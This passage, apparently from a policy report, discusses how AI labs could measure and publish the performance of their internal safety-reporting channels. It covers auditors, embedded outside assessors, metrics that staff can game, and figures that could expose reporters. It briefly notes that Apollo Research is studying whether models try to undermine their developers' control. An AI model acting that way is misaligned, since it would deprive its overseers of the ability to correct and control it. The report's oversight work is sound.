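Publishing is common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. It also cites ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing advanced chips, which publishes its whistleblowing policy. ASML's annual reports also include the number of concerns raised through its Speak Up system. Outsiders can use such counts to calculate the rate per 100 staff and track changes in it, but not to judge how well the company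 handled the concerns.

NASA is a better model in one respect, because it has also published how recipients responded to its safety alerts. A lab could similarly publish how many recommended fixes it made, refused or hadn't finished.

### Who should do the measuring

Compliance staff have to keep the records, since they handle the reports. But they shouldn't be the only people who calculate the results, because they would be evaluating their own work. At the invented lab, they would have given themselves a perfect score for informing the board.

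Internal auditors are better placed to check them. They could reread a random sample of closed cases and send test reports without warning the handlers. Few could judge whether 80 missing biology tasks matter, though, so they would need help from a technical expert outside the teams under review. They should send their findings straight to an independent director, who can ask why a figure has changed and make sure somebody fixes the problem.

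Many companies do much less than this. In ASIC's survey, 30% never reviewed whether their whistleblower programme was effective, and 58% hadn't asked staff for feedback on it or on the company's speak-up culture in the past year.

#### The outside assessors

The evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 could also check the channels. Their role at Anthropic seems broad enough to include this. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as writing that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Anthropic's safety framework commits the company to investigating reports of noncompliance and protecting the people who make them, so METR could reasonably ask to check whether it keeps those commitments. It would be better if Anthropic explicitly included this in METR's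 role, because staff might then tell METR about reports that the company had not acted on.

METR's researchers may not be the best people to check whether a compliance team answers its messages, because that is closer to ordinary auditing than to testing a model. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

Two of the four assessors at OpenAI have described their remits, and neither remit includes the internal reporting channel. Apollo Research has six people there for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment evaluations. OpenAI has a protocol for employee discussions and attestation, so assessors may hear about the channel from staff, but hearing a few complaints would not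 replace access to the case records.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. A lab could include its reporting channel in such evaluations by making a testable claim about it, for example that a qualified person reads every safety report within one working day. An assessor with access to the case records could check that claim in an afternoon.

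The assessors' independence is a problem. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it is too small, too close to Anthropic, and reliant on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An engineer might hesitate to describe her report to someone who knows her manager socially. But METR could still be an improvement on an internal auditor, who might depend on that manager for pay or promotion.

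Labs can also limit what assessors publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence for them. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. That would be a poor reason to hide how many test reports went missing, because the number wouldn't help a competitor train a better model.

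### Targets that staff can game

Most of these figures become less reliable once somebody's bonus depends on them. If a lab wants fewer reports, managers may discourage staff from filing them, as some did at the FAA. If it wants more, managers may ask their teams to report trivial problems.

A target for closing cases quickly is particularly easy to meet without resolving them. In 2025, organisations in NAVEX's data closed between 15% and 25% of reports within a day, depending on the category. NAVEX warns that many of these cases are marked closed while another department is still investigating them. A lab should keep a case open until someone has dealt with the problem, even if the compliance team has passed it on.

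The substantiation rate can rise even if investigations don't improve. If the invented lab reclassified 10 of its 25 untrue reports as "insufficient information", its rate on NAVEX's formula would rise from 44% to 57%. Dividing substantiated reports by all 54 closed reports would still give 37%, which is a good reason to calculate the rate that way.

The capture rate is harder to manipulate, but a lab could inflate it by classifying fewer events as incidents or by accepting too easily that nobody knew about them. Someone outside the affected team should decide what counts as an incident and whether anyone knew about it. The safest use of all these figures is to find problems in the channel, not to reward or punish its staff.

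### Counts that identify people

Published figures can expose a reporter even without naming anyone. Suppose a lab's figures show one substantiated complaint about biological-weapons tests in the quarter when it delayed a launch. The testing team will know which complaint it was and may be able to guess who filed it.

Leaving out a small number does not always conceal it. Suppose the invented lab publishes its total of 60 reports, lists 41 about workplace conduct, 12 about security and five about safety tests, and leaves out the number about misleading statements because it is too small. Anyone can subtract the three published numbers from 60 and get two. The lab would have to merge that category with another or leave out a second number as well.

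Publishing yearly instead of quarterly also makes it harder to connect a report with a particular launch. For the rarest and most sensitive categories, a lab could publish only a multi-year total, or give its counts to an outside body that combines them with other labs' counts. The directors and the auditor still need the full figures each quarter, so that a lab that loses three test reports in January can find out why before the annual report.
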